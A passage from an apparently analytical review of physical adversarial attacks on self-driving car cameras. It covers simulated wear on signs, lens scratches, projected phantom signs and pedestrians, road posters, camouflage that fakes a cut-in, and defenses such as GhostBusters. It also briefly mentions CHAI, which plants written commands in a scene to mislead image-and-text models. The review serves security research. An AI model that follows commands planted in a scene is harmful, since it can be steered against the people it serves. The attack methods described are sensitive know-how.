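Wear lasts longer. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a GAN on about 2,300 pictures each of damaged and undamaged signs to add realistic rust, cracks, dirt and fading to a clean sign. A list of numbers controls how the damage looks. Their attack, AdvWT, again uses the classifier's confidence scores, this time to change those numbers until the classifier makes a mistake.

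AdvWT misled eight classifiers on an average of 91% of images in one dataset and 93% in another. On clean signs, the classifiers' average error rates were about 10% and 4%. Damage designed for one classifier misled the others less often, in 45% to 64% of cases on the first dataset and 28% to 41% on the second.

Real wear is much less harmful. An ordinary classifier in the same study recognised 90% of signs with real damage, and 95% after training on AdvWT's images. Signs do become damaged over time, but the particular pattern that misleads a classifier would rarely arise by accident, even though the paper describes its damage as emerging "passively over time". For their physical test, the researchers printed altered speed limit signs and photographed them with a phone. The classifier misread the examples they show, but they give no success rate.

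### What an inspector would see

Etim cites an earlier attack with fallen leaves, which offers the attacker "plausible deniability" because a leaf on a sign could have come from a nearby tree. Such a mark can help the attacker in two ways. It may be hard to detect, so that nobody knows the camera or sign is impaired, and even if people notice it, they may not realize that a person caused it.

Making a mark look like weather or wear mainly helps an attacker avoid suspicion. Software can detect a blocked or blurred view without identifying where the dirt came from, and a road worker can clear snow from a sign without suspecting anyone. A natural appearance can even shorten the attack, since people wipe off dust and replace worn signs. It helps the attacker avoid detection only where people are used to the damage and no longer act on it. Li and colleagues expect a viewer who notices the dots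 in their video to dismiss them as "some dust on the camera". Viewers of the video may do so, but anyone who cleans the lens will find a printed film.

An inspector can therefore get very different impressions from the camera's images and from the object that alters them. Han and colleagues designed EvilEye's patterns to resemble lens distortion, mainly to deceive investigators who review the footage after an accident. The device is slightly larger than a smartwatch and sits in front of the camera, so it would be obvious to anyone looking at the car.

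SLASH is harder to detect, mainly because the streak appears only in certain light. A mechanic who checks the camera's picture in a workshop might see nothing wrong. A lamp held at the right angle would show the scratch, but the mechanic could not tell from two short lines that somebody had calculated their positions.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ordinary wear has scratched one camera cover in 50 and that attackers have scratched one in a million. Then only one scratch in 20,000 is deliberate. An investigator could simulate a scratch and compare it with random ones. If it does more harm than 99% of them, and every designed scratch would pass that test, the chance that it is deliberate rises to about one in 200. That still wouldn't justify an accusation without other evidence, such as matching scratches on several cars or a recording of somebody at the camera.

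The evidence of realism is weaker for signs. Irshad and colleagues asked 32 people to rate pictures of signs from 1 (highly unrealistic) to 5 (highly realistic). Real signs averaged 4.17, AdvWT's signs 3.66, signs altered with simulated laser beams 2.17, and signs altered with simulated shadows 1.66. People evidently found AdvWT's damage fairly convincing in small pictures, but a road worker who touched the sign would notice that the rust and cracks were printed on a smooth surface.

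## Fake obstacles and spoofed detections

Snow on a sign or dots on a lens mostly make a perception system miss an object or misread it. An attacker can also make the system report an object in the wrong place or report one that does not exist.

| Outcome | Example | Likely effect on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | A film on the lens makes a detector miss stop signs | Fails to slow down |
| Misread | Snow turns a stop sign into a speed limit sign | Follows the wrong rule |
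| Misplaced | A scratched lens cover makes an SUV seem 7 metres too close | Brakes too late or for no reason |
| Invented | A projector casts a pedestrian onto an empty road | Brakes for no reason |

These categories overlap. A camera system that reads a number in an advertisement as a speed limit has both misread a real object and detected a sign that isn't there. A parked car that the system misplaces by two metres can appear to block the lane, just as a nonexistent car would. *SABER* (2025) demonstrates misplacement with a patterned object that, when placed beside a car, shifts the detector's bounding box for that car. In a small physical test, the patterned object disrupted detection, while a plain grey cylinder used as a control in the same position did not.

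Wang, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* that hiding an object usually requires physical access to it. To create a false detection, an attacker may need access only to a patch of road.

### What a false object must get past

A false object has to get past the detector's threshold and the tracker just as a real one does, and it affects driving only if its estimated position is in or near the car's path.

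Making a tracker accept a fake object takes far fewer frames than making it drop a real one. With the tracker settings that Jia and colleagues describe, a fake object must be detected 6 times in a row, while a real one must be missed 60 times. Shifting an object's tracked position can take even fewer frames, because the tracker has already accepted the object.

The false object's image also has to change realistically as the car moves. A real pedestrian's image doubles in height as the example car approaches from 60 metres to 30. A picture painted on the road grows similarly. A mark on the lens stays the same size and in the same place, so a system that estimates distance from size would treat it as an object travelling ahead at the car's own speed. The planner would then be unlikely to brake hard.

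Finally, other evidence may contradict the camera's detection. Radar or lidar might find nothing at that position, and a flat picture moves through the image differently from a solid object. Whether this helps depends on which evidence the car's software gives priority to. Fake traffic signs face fewer of these checks because real signs are also flat and the software doesn't need to predict their movement.

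### Projected signs and pedestrians

The first phantom study, *MobilBye* (Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues, 2019), tested the Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on unit with a windscreen camera and a small display that only warns the driver. Nassi and colleagues projected speed limit signs onto a white screen and drove towards it at about 25 km/h.

The unit accepted signs in the wrong colours, even in black and white, but rejected all seven wrong shapes, including a triangle and a star. The researchers also projected 21 speed limits that real signs do not use. The unit displayed a limit for six of them, for example reading 69 as 60 and 180 as 110. The paper concludes that such signs mislead the system. However, the unit ignored the other 15, so it may well compare numbers with a list of real limits.

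A sign that appeared for a tenth of a second, or about three frames at 30 frames per second, was enough to fool the unit. In a demonstration in city traffic, the researchers projected a speed-limit sign from a drone, and the unit displayed a limit of 90 km/h where the real limit was 30. The unit does not control the car, so the danger depends on whether the driver believes the display.

The same group at Ben-Gurion University then studied a car that brakes by itself. *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) covers the Mobileye unit and two hardware versions of the Tesla Model X (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance system). The group defines a phantom as a "depthless visual object" that a system takes for a real one. On a closed road, they projected a pedestrian in front of a Tesla with its cruise control set to 18 mph (29 km/h). The car showed a pedestrian on its display and slowed to 14 mph (23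 km/h), well short of an emergency stop. The first version of the paper, from January 2020, also lists steering into the oncoming lane among the possible effects.

They next measured how briefly a phantom could appear and still be recognised. When they projected stop signs onto a white screen 2 metres in front of the Tesla, it recognised every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds. *Demo* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in which they hid a stop sign in half a second of a McDonald's advertisement and played it on a television in the middle of a campus road. The Tesla, driving on Autopilot, stopped. On their website, Nassi and colleagues report the same reaction to a sign that lasted only 125 milliseconds, or fewer than four frames at 30 frames per second. A tracker with the settings above would not open a track in that time, so the car apparently reacted to stop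 signs on less evidence than such a tracker needs for an obstacle.

These demonstrations used cars from 2020 or earlier on closed roads. They prove the reaction was possible, but they do not measure how often it would happen in ordinary traffic or show how a current Tesla would respond.

The Model X braked even though there was no solid pedestrian for its radar and ultrasonic sensors to detect. Nassi and colleagues suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, in which the car acts on the camera's detection when the sensors disagree. Tesla has not confirmed this, but such a policy would make sense, because a car that brakes only when camera and radar agree will not brake for a real pedestrian that the radar misses. The result also complicates the idea that radar had been filtering out the false detections in NHTSA's Tesla investigation, since radar did not filter out this one.

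### Checking light, surface, context and depth

The group's countermeasure, GhostBusters, uses only the camera. Whenever a detector reports a sign, four small neural networks each examine one aspect of it:

- The light network looks at brightness, because a projected sign usually gives off more light than a real one reflects.
- The surface network looks for textures such as bricks or leaves showing through the sign.
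- The context network sees only the surroundings, with the sign itself masked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
- The depth network looks at how parts of the image move between frames. As the car drives, near objects shift more than distant ones, while everything in a flat projection shifts together with the surface behind it.

A fifth network combines their outputs. In tests, GhostBusters detected 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any real signs. A single network trained on the same task detected 97.6%. Adding GhostBusters cut the success rate of phantom signs against seven sign detectors from about 90% on average to below 1%. Each check takes about 1.2 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a car.

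The zero rate of wrongly rejected real signs is uncertain because the test set had only 5,108 images. If half of them showed real signs, a system that wrongly rejected one real sign in 2,000 would still have more than a one-in-four chance of making no such mistake in the test. The test also provides little evidence about performance with pedestrians, in daylight or in rain, because the real signs came from night drives through a city and the phantoms from projections onto nine surfaces.

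### A speed limit in a lottery advertisement

A printed phantom needs no projector and emits no light. In *bAdvertisement*, Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) described an attacker who could hack a printing company and alter an advertisement before it goes on the back of a bus. They again tested the Mobileye 630 PRO. To check whether its detections depended on a sign's surroundings, they projected signs onto the leaves of a tree, and the unit still detected them as signs.

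The researchers then took a lottery advertisement with its winning numbers in circles and changed one number to match a real speed limit. In a closed car park, they attached the print to the back of a car and followed it in a second car. The unit displayed a limit of 30 km/h in one run and 50 in another. The researchers present this as a second attack scenario, but the 50 was already in the original advertisement. An ordinary lottery poster could therefore cause the same error by chance, much as a Tesla once mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign. The study gives no success rate for either number.

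Printed fake signs would probably weaken several of GhostBusters' checks. Like a real sign, a printed one is flat and smooth, and it reflects light the same way. Context remains useful, because real speed limit signs rarely appear in a row of lottery numbers on a moving vehicle.

Nassi and colleagues propose three other checks. Real signs could carry a machine-readable code containing their location and a digital signature, cars could compare the signs they detect with a shared database, or a depth sensor could check that a detected sign is a solid object. The first two depend on the car knowing where it is, so false GPS signals could defeat them. A solid counterfeit sign would pass the third. The database may also lack temporary signs at roadworks, which cars must obey even before anyone has added them.

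### Posters and paintings on the road

Two studies from late 2025 put the false obstacle on the road surface. Wang and colleagues trained a GAN to make car-sized posters that look like asphalt to people but that detectors locating objects in 3D from several cameras would detect as vehicles. They used software to place posters at 2,000 positions in nuScenes scenes, 7 to 10 metres from the car, and counted a success when the detector reported an object within 2 metres of the poster's centre.

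Across six detectors, the posters succeeded in 37% to 63% of attempts. The controls are unusually good. Without a poster, the rate was at most 1.5%, so few of the false detections would have occurred anyway. Random posters succeeded in 1% to 8% of attempts, and a flat photograph of a real vehicle in 6% to 45%. For one detector, the photograph (45%) did almost as well as the designed poster (49%), which suggests that any picture on the ground that looks enough like a car could cause a false detection.

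However, Wang and colleagues counted every detection with a confidence score above 0.1. A car with a threshold of 0.5 would discard many of these boxes. Posters prepared on one detector also transferred poorly to others, with success rates between 2.4% and about 25% in the tests the researchers discuss.

They also printed a poster and tested it with a real camera and a detector they had trained for that camera:

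| Condition | Frames with a false vehicle |
|---|---|
| In sunlight | 49% |
| Partly covered | 44% |
| Wrinkled | 40% |
| In shade | 28% |
| Indoors | 20% |

At 50 km/h, a car covers the 3 metres between 10 and 7 metres from the poster in about six frames. If each frame had an independent 49% chance of a false detection, the chance of six in a row would be only 1.5%. The real chance is probably higher because consecutive frames look alike, but the study counts frames rather than tracks, so it doesn't show how much higher. If the car did register the poster as an obstacle at 10 metres, it would brake hard but still roll over it, and the main danger would be to the traffic behind.

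In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) tested anamorphic paintings of cars in CARLA, a driving simulator. Such paintings look stretched from most angles but like solid objects from one viewpoint. Four detectors that were not used to design the paintings detected the painted cars in every frame at certain distances, mostly 7 metres or closer. A map of which parts of the picture influenced one detector highlighted the wheels and rear edges. The study reports no tests on a real road and no comparison with a flat photograph of a car, which Wang and colleagues' results suggest could also work.

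### A parked car that seems to cut in

To make a perception system detect a vehicle that does not exist, an attacker must get the tracker to accept a new track. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids that step by making a real car appear to move in a way it does not.

One attack covers a car, which can be parked, with a fixed pattern. As another car approaches and passes, its camera records the pattern from a changing angle, and the pattern pushes the detector's box a little further towards the passing car's lane in each frame. The tracker registers this shift as sideways movement, the prediction software extends the movement into the future, and the planner brakes because the patterned car appears to be cutting in.

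A small shift in the box can be enough to make a car seem to drift towards the lane. In one set of tests, the box was off by an average of 0.18 metres in the first frame, 0.37 in the second and 0.70 in the third. Labelled frames in nuScenes are normally half a second apart, so if the shift is sideways, the car seems to drift at about 0.5 metres per second. At that speed, it would move another 1.6 metres closer to the lane in the next three seconds.

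Ju and colleagues tested 220 scenes from nuScenes with three camera-based detectors: BEVDet, BEVDepth and FastBEV++. They fed the detections into two complete chains of tracking, prediction and planning software. An attack succeeded if the planner braked at 3 metres per second squared or more within the three frames. (The emergency stop in the running example requires about 7.)

For the two largest groups of scenes, with an SUV or a saloon car ahead on the right, they designed the pattern on four fifths of the scenes and tested it on the rest:

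| Measure, averaged over both groups and all three detectors | Result |
|---|---|
| Shift of the box in the third frame | 0.52 m |
| Scenes in which the shift grew from frame to frame | 71% |
| Average error in the car's predicted path | 2.8 m and 3.0 m |
| Closest approach of the predicted path to the passing car's planned path | 1.7 m and 1.5 m |
| Scenes with hard braking | 55% and 62% |

Where the table gives two figures, there is one for each of the two software chains. The abstract's "up to 87.5%" comes from a smaller test, in which seven of eight scenes with a van led to hard braking. The researchers designed the pattern for that test on the same eight scenes they tested it on, so the 55% and 62% are better estimates of how well it would work in a new scene.

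These figures lack a baseline because Ju and colleagues do not report how often the planners braked hard in the same scenes without a pattern, or with a random one. When they removed the part of the search that pushes the box in the chosen direction, the pattern still led to hard braking in 16% and 23% of scenes, compared with 58% and 65% for the full method on the same detector. Some of the braking may therefore have little to do with the false cut-in.

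The attacker also has to know which detector the target uses. A pattern designed for one detector moved another detector's bounding box by at most 0.13 metres in the third frame. Patterns transferred much better between an SUV and a saloon car, in either direction, moving the box by about 0.35 metres.

The study did not test the patterns on real painted cars. The researchers drew them onto recorded images, using a three-dimensional model of each car, and varied the car's position and angle during the search to make the pattern more robust. Yuan and Zhang's patches lost almost all their effect at steep angles when printed, and the attack in this study depends on the pattern working from several angles in the right order.

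### What weather changes

No published study appears to have made a camera detect a false obstacle using only rain, fog, snow or ice. In the closest cases, something besides the weather contributed. Walz and colleagues' camera detected small, distant cars in spray, but the rear lights of a real car caused those detections. The stereo camera that detected a surface 2 metres away had a scratched lens. Spray alone does produce phantom obstacles in lidar.

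This gap may reflect the difficulty of the task as well as a lack of attempts. Weather mostly removes contrast and detail, while a false car detection seems to require wheels and edges. Falling rain also changes constantly. If random streaks produced a false car in the same place in 10% of frames, independently each time, six such frames in a row would still take about 10 hours of rain on average. Drops on the lens last long enough, but they are too blurred to look like a wheel, and they don't grow in the image as the car moves forward.

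Weather and light can still affect false objects that an attacker makes by other means. The available measurements are few:

| Condition | False object | Measured effect | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening and night | Projected sign | Works best then, though possible at all hours | Real car |
| Evening and night | Road painting | Success score 0.62 and 0.63, against 0.71 in sun | Simulator |
| Rain | Road painting | Success score 0.56, against 0.71 in sun | Simulator |
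| Shade | Road poster | 28% of frames, against 49% in sun | Real camera |
| Brighter light | False cut-in | Larger shift of the box | Edited images |

Projections work better in darkness because there is less daylight to wash them out. Nassi and colleagues established this by driving past their projected sign 20 times in every hour of the day. The pedestrian warning on the same Mobileye unit works only in daylight, however, so a pedestrian projected at night would not trigger it. Printed and painted objects depend on ambient light or headlights, and the other results in the table all point to weaker effects in poor light. Ju and colleagues caution that brightness may have varied together with other factors in their recorded scenes.

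Simulated rain lowered the road painting's success score by 22%. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, summarises the success rate at distances from 3 to 9 metres. Shuvo and Hossain attribute the drop to reflections from the water and to motion blur. That explanation fits the physics of wet asphalt, but the result depends on how accurately the simulator models a wet road. Wang and colleagues did not test their posters in rain or at night. They suspect that the posters would perform poorly because the camera would lose much of the pattern, and they note that detectors already struggle to find real vehicles at night.

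Nobody seems to have measured how these attacks perform in fog, in snow or on wet asphalt, so the effects described here are inferred. Fog should barely affect a poster that works from 10 metres away. At that distance, the poster would keep 82% of its contrast with 150 metres of visibility and 55% with 50 metres. Snow would cover a poster completely. Fog would dim a projector's beam, and wet asphalt would reflect much of the beam away from the car, but fresh snow could make a good white screen.

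Results for hidden objects are a poor guide to how weather affects fake obstacles, because bad weather can help an attacker hide something that a detector already barely recognises. In *AdvSerial* (2026), patches that hide pedestrians from roadside cameras had their highest success rate, 79%, in foggy rain and on clear nights. However, *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) found that fog and rain weakened most camouflage for hiding vehicles by obscuring the patterns.

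Bad weather could also make false objects harder to reject. Haze and blur remove the surface texture that GhostBusters uses, and glare on a wet road changes the brightness. If spray fills the lidar's view with false echoes, the lidar becomes less reliable for checking the camera's detections. These weaknesses are plausible, but the phantom studies did not test them.

The choice of confidence threshold may matter more. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* uses a separate threshold for each kind of weather to recover missed objects, with a stated increase in false detections. That increase could be larger with an attacker on the road, because a lower threshold in fog would also admit more of the weak detections that a poster or painting produces. Wang and colleagues' success rates, which count every score above 0.1, suggest how many false vehicles might pass if a manufacturer lowered the threshold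 that far.

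## Whether the attacks work on moving vehicles

A pattern that misleads a detector in edited pictures is a danger in traffic only if five statements are all true:

1. A harmful pattern exists.
2. Somebody can make it from real materials.
3. It keeps working as the distance, light and weather change.
4. Its effect gets past the tracker and the planner and changes how the car drives.
5. It gives the attacker something that mud on the lens would not.

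Even the fixed masks of Marchisio and colleagues misled networks, so few researchers would dispute that harmful patterns exist. It is less clear how much more harm a chosen pattern does, because the rain that Zhai and colleagues chose kept only a small advantage over ordinary rain on networks they had not used in the search.

People can also make such patterns physically, though they are then somewhat less effective. In *Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023), a pattern on the camera misled detectors in 83.31% of 2,624 outdoor samples with real road signs. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) found that a printed patch had a weaker effect than the same patch edited into images.

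### Distance, light and weather

A pattern on a sign or a vehicle shrinks in the image with distance. A detail 5 centimetres wide covers about 8 pixels of the example camera's image at 10 metres, but 1.4 pixels at 60 metres. If the software reduces the image to a width of 640 pixels, the detail at 60 metres covers less than half a pixel.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) also found that printed patches lose much of their effect with distance. In photographs of 30 patches, the detector's average precision rose from 60% at close range to 85% at 9 metres, the longest distance tested. The example car needs 14 metres to stop, so a patch that hides a pedestrian only at shorter distances takes effect after the car should already have braked.

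Bright light weakened the patches too. In *Breaking the Illusion*, the printed patch stopped working once the image became so bright that pixels reached their maximum value. *TPatch* (2024) tests a patch that stays harmless until the attacker triggers it. It reports nearly 100% success at 100, 400 and 2,000 lux, but even 2,000 lux is dimmer than an overcast noon. The study is also one of the few with a moving car. Success was 96% or higher at 5, 10 and 15 km/h, and the researchers went no faster for safety reasons.

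No published study appears to have measured an adversarial patch with an ordinary camera in real rain, fog or snow. The nearest is *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), in which volunteers wore clothing designed to hide them from a thermal camera. The clothing worked in 78.08% of images in sunshine, 75.83% under cloud and 74.58% in fog, with 1,200 images for each condition. The researchers attribute the similar results to thermal cameras' ability to see through fog, so an ordinary camera might give quite different results.

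Simulations point in both directions:

- *AdvSerial*'s patches, which worked best in foggy rain and on clear nights, hid pedestrians only 8 to 12 metres from the camera. In fog with 150 metres of visibility, a patch keeps 79% of its contrast at 12 metres and 30% at 60 metres.
- *CHAI* (2025) attacks models that process both images and text by placing written commands in the scene. With a software rain filter over the images, it still succeeded in more than half of the attempts in every application. Large letters probably survive blur better than finely coloured patterns do.
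- In the driving simulations of Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, heavy rain blurred the attacker's own pattern so much that the attack failed.

Real rain might blur a pattern mainly by wetting the lens. According to Kanazawa and Uchida's formula, heavy rain removes only about 3% of the contrast over 12 metres. If the pattern is on the back of a moving vehicle, the vehicle's tyres also throw spray between the pattern and the camera.

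A pattern must also work from several angles. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues tested this on a full-size car in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026). They attacked systems that combine images from six cameras into one internal, overhead map of the surroundings. Earlier camouflage targeted a detector's confidence scores. Lyu and colleagues instead compared the map with and without the car in the scene, and adjusted the camouflage to change the part of the map where the car stood. Adjusting it to change the whole map had almost no effect in simulation, because the car occupies only about 3% of the map.

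The researchers printed the camouflage, stuck it onto an Audi and photographed the car from 150 combinations of angle and distance. The table shows the share of cars that a system detected in normal paint but missed in camouflage. CNCA is an earlier camouflage designed for single-camera detectors.

| Perception system | CNCA | New camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base (used in the search) | 30% | 50% |
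| BEVFormer-small | 29% | 47% |
| BEVDet-R50 | 43% | 64% |
| BEVDet-R50-CBGS | 35% | 42% |

The new camouflage hid the car in an average of 51% of cases on the three systems that the researchers had not used to design it. This is unusually good evidence that a pattern can work on unfamiliar software. CNCA, another strange pattern that was not designed for these systems, serves as a rough control, though a random pattern would have been better. CNCA hid the car in about a third of cases, so some of the new camouflage's effect may come simply from the car looking unusual.

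The test used separate photographs and no tracker. If the system detected the car in 49% of frames, independently from frame to frame, a tracker with the settings that Jia and colleagues describe would need about 140 frames, or 4.7 seconds, to open a track. It would almost never delete an existing track. Real misses would be more clustered, because a camouflage that works from one angle keeps working until the angle changes.

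### Cars that remember signs

A detector can fail often without affecting how the car drives. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested three well-known object-hiding attacks on four detectors, together with the tracking, planning and control software that follows them. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), attacks in that study that made the detector miss more than 70% of objects could still fail to change what the car did. The 2023 study also proposed an attack designed around the whole system, so a tracker may not stop attackers who plan for it.

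Tests on finished products are rare. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Its altered speed limit signs consistently misled a car, although the researchers had no access to its software. Nassi and colleagues later misled a Mobileye unit and Teslas with projected images of signs and pedestrians.

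These demonstrations prove that some attacks work on some cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, gives a better idea of how often such attacks succeed. The researchers tried published attacks on four production car models, and 28 of the 30 combinations failed, a success rate of 6.67% compared with 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. A few attacks nevertheless had a 100% success rate against certain functions of certain cars.

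The paper identifies memory as a likely reason for the low rate. Three of the four cars keep a recognised sign in memory until they have passed its position, even if the detector misses it in later frames. An attack therefore has to work during the entire approach to hide a stop sign from such a car, but may need to work only briefly to fake one.

Suppose a camera can read a sign from 30 metres away. At 50 km/h and 30 frames per second, it records 65 frames before the car reaches the sign. If frames are independent and one recognition is enough to store a sign, the chances are:

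| Frames in which the attack works | Real sign stays hidden throughout | Fake sign registers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | almost 0% | 96% |
| 95% | 4% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 52% | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 94% | almost 100% |

If a car stores a sign after recognizing it once, an attack that hides the sign in 95% of frames would nearly always fail, even though it would score well in a paper that counts frames. A fake sign would nearly always succeed even if the detector accepted it in only 5% of frames. A manufacturer can reduce this risk by requiring several recognitions before the car stores a sign, but real signs would then also take longer to register.

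The researchers drove at only 5 mph (8 km/h), in sunshine. At that speed the camera records about 400 frames over the same 30 metres, so an attack that works in 99% of frames has a 2% chance of hiding the sign throughout, instead of 52%. The slow speed therefore made the sign harder to hide, although a faster car blurs the pattern more. The 6.67% figure is good evidence that published success rates don't apply to commercial cars, but it isn't an estimate for normal traffic or for rain.

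Memory helps against only some weather-like disturbances. Falling rain or snow rarely hides a sign in every frame. A drop on the lens stays in place, but a roadside sign moves across the image as the car approaches. Between 60 and 10 metres, a sign 3 metres to one side of the example car's path moves more than 400 pixels, while a 4-millimetre drop completely hides only a central patch 55 pixels wide. The car will probably recognise the sign at some point. Snow stuck to the sign moves with it and can cover it for the whole approach, so the car may never recognise the sign.

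A pedestrian straight ahead gets less protection. They stay near the middle of the image, possibly behind the same drop, and because they move, the car cannot rely on a stored position for them.

### Attacks on the whole driving system

In a closed-loop test, the software's steering and braking determine what the camera captures next. A small error may grow as the car drifts, or disappear when the car corrects itself. Most of these tests use simulators, and several recent ones test end-to-end systems, in which a network turns camera images directly into a planned path or steering commands.

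JackZebra, an attack by Sun and colleagues, tries to lead a car to the wrong destination without a crash. The attacker drives about 12 metres ahead with a screen on the back of their vehicle. The screen shows one of five prepared patterns, each of which pushes the following car's steering in a certain direction. A rear camera observes the car's response, and the attacker's software switches patterns when the car turns too little or too much, so no single pattern has to work perfectly.

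The researchers prepared the patterns with a search that changed the pattern to increase the steering error, while changing the background and navigation signals to reduce it. Patterns that still cause errors after these changes should cope better with new surroundings. In the main tests, the attacker had access to the target model's internals but could not see its outputs or planned route during the drive.

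In the simulator CARLA, the attack brought the car to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes with each of the two driving models tested, SimLingo and TCP. The attack succeeded less often on routes with more junctions, from 25 of 26 attempts with one junction to 20 of 26 with three. Several failures had causes unrelated to the patterns, such as simulator crashes and narrow roads.

The paper does not report how often the same models would follow a vehicle with a blank screen. This control matters because a network trained on human driving may tend to follow the vehicle in front anyway. The steering also moved in the intended direction after only 73% to 79% of pattern changes, and a random response would do so about half the time.

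Sun and colleagues tested the attack on one route in 14 combinations of rain, cloud and sunlight. The car followed the attacker's entire route in 11 of them. The attack failed in heavy rain at noon and at sunset. It also failed on a cloudy evening without heavy rain, when low sun reflected off the back of the attacker's vehicle and changed the pattern's colours. Because the tests used only one route, they show some ways the attack can fail but not how often it would.

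The physical test used two small model cars indoors, with a phone as the screen. The pattern for "left" turned the wheels 20.5 degrees to the left on average, and the pattern for "right" turned them 10 to 13 degrees to the right, compared with at most 1.4 degrees without a pattern. The test shows that a real camera can pick up the patterns from a real screen, but not that the attack works on a full-size car, which may also compare its position with a map and detect that it has left the route.

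In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) also ran closed-loop tests, attacking two driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1.1-kilometre route in CARLA. One attack blurs the image, as sound waves can do by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. Another adds coloured stripes, as electromagnetic interference can, and the third adds faint traces of objects that are not there. None of the three imitates weather, though blur is the closest to a wet lens.

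The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, and 0.7 for running a red light.

| Blurred frames | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74 |
| One in 11 | 36 | 70 |
| One in 4 | 18 | 26 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Both models did very badly when every frame was blurred, even though the attack did not affect their other sensors. The smaller differences are much less reliable. Transfuser's score of 36 reflects two collisions with vehicles on a single route, and chance could easily add or remove one. The stripe results show how noisy the scores are. Interfuser scored 100 with medium-strength stripes on every frame but lower without an attack, because in the undisturbed run it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. A convincing comparison would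 repeat each test on many routes.

Sahu and colleagues also trained a small network to recognise the three attacks. It compares overlapping views from three cameras at two successive moments, since an attack often makes them disagree. It labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly. Those samples came from a different route than the training data, but the simulator and the three attacks were the same, and the attackers did not try to evade the detector. Another method, not trained on the attacks, could partly separate blurred images from clean ones but could not separate the other attacked images, so a new kind of attack might well go unnoticed.

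The perfect score also does not rule out false alarms. There were none in 1,780 clean samples, but the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 600, which would mean one every 30 seconds at 20 checks per second. The results also do not show separately how the network labels ordinary rain, which can blur an image without an attack.

*Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on planners that generate several possible paths and score them. For one planner, the share of cases with an unsafe time to collision (the time until impact if nothing changes) rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. The patches caused frontal collisions but did not make the car leave the road or drive the wrong way. As in the other studies, the attacks affected driving in simulation, but the physical evidence is much weaker. No one appears to have published a test in which a designed weather-like pattern made a full-size car, driving itself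 in traffic conditions, fail to brake.

### What the attacker gains over mud

Even an attack that works may not be worth the effort if an easier method would do the same job. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) makes much the same point as Gilmer and colleagues did with their example of knocking over a stop sign. Covering the sign with a plastic sheet would also work, although either method would fool some human drivers too. Mud on a lens affects only the camera, takes seconds to apply and requires no knowledge of the software.

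A designed pattern can be better than mud for an attacker who wants a particular error. Mud can hide a pedestrian, but it can't reliably make a parked car appear to cut in, as Ju and colleagues' camouflage did in simulation, or lead a car to a chosen address. Zolfi and colleagues' film left most objects other than stop signs visible, and a car is less likely to flag a camera fault when it detects everything else normally.

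A designed mark can also be harder than mud for the driver or the software to notice before a trip starts. Mud impairs the camera at once, while the scratch that He and colleagues describe does little until a bright light hits it. The scratch affects only the chosen car, so it suits someone who wants to harm one person. Altering or removing a sign is a more efficient way to disrupt traffic.

These advantages depend on control, which real conditions reduce. For example, a scratch designed for the wrong model may only cause missed detections, which mud would cause with far less work. If an attacker only wants the car to miss things, sabotage with mud is probably the more practical threat.

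### How engineering standards divide the problem

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with the safety of the intended functionality and covers hazards such as fog that hides a pedestrian. Engineers look for such "triggering conditions", estimate how often cars will meet them, and improve or restrict the system until the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, which a second international standard covers.

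Under ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, engineers list what an attacker could target, how they might do it and how much harm would result. They then rate how feasible each attack is, for example by the time, expertise, equipment, inside knowledge and opportunity it requires.

A pattern that imitates weather falls under the security standard if somebody made it and under the safety standard if it arose by chance. The distinction can change the assessment completely. Suppose a certain scratch hides pedestrians and occurs by chance on one car in ten million, but anyone with a published recipe could make it in a minute. A safety engineer might reasonably accept the risk from ordinary wear, but a security engineer could not dismiss the scratch as rare, because an attacker can make it deliberately.

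When safety and security teams divide the work this way, the safety team may leave out mud thrown at a lens because the act is deliberate, and the security team may do the same because nobody has touched the electronics or software. Yet the safety team's tests with ordinary mud already cover most of the effects.

The two teams can avoid such gaps by sharing their findings. If a search turns up a harmful scratch, the safety team can check how many worn covers have similar scratches, while the security team works out how easily someone could copy it.

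## Heating, cleaning and protecting the lens

*Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) points out that dirt on the lens is easier to deal with than weather in the air, because a water spray or an ultrasonic device can remove it. The same hardware works on mud whether passing traffic splashed it on the lens or someone put it there deliberately.

### How long it takes to melt the ice

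Suppose ice 1 millimetre thick covers the example camera's protective cover, which has an area of 10 square centimetres. The ice weighs 0.917 grams. A heater has to warm it to the melting point and then melt it:

- Warming it from −10 °C to 0 °C takes 0.917 × 2.1 × 10 = 19 joules, because each gram of ice needs 2.1 joules per degree.
- Melting it takes 0.917 × 334 = 306 joules, because each gram needs 334 joules.

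The total is 325 joules. A 5-watt heater supplies that in 65 seconds if no heat escapes, and a car at 50 km/h travels 900 metres in that time. Warming a 2-millimetre glass cover as well adds about 8 seconds.

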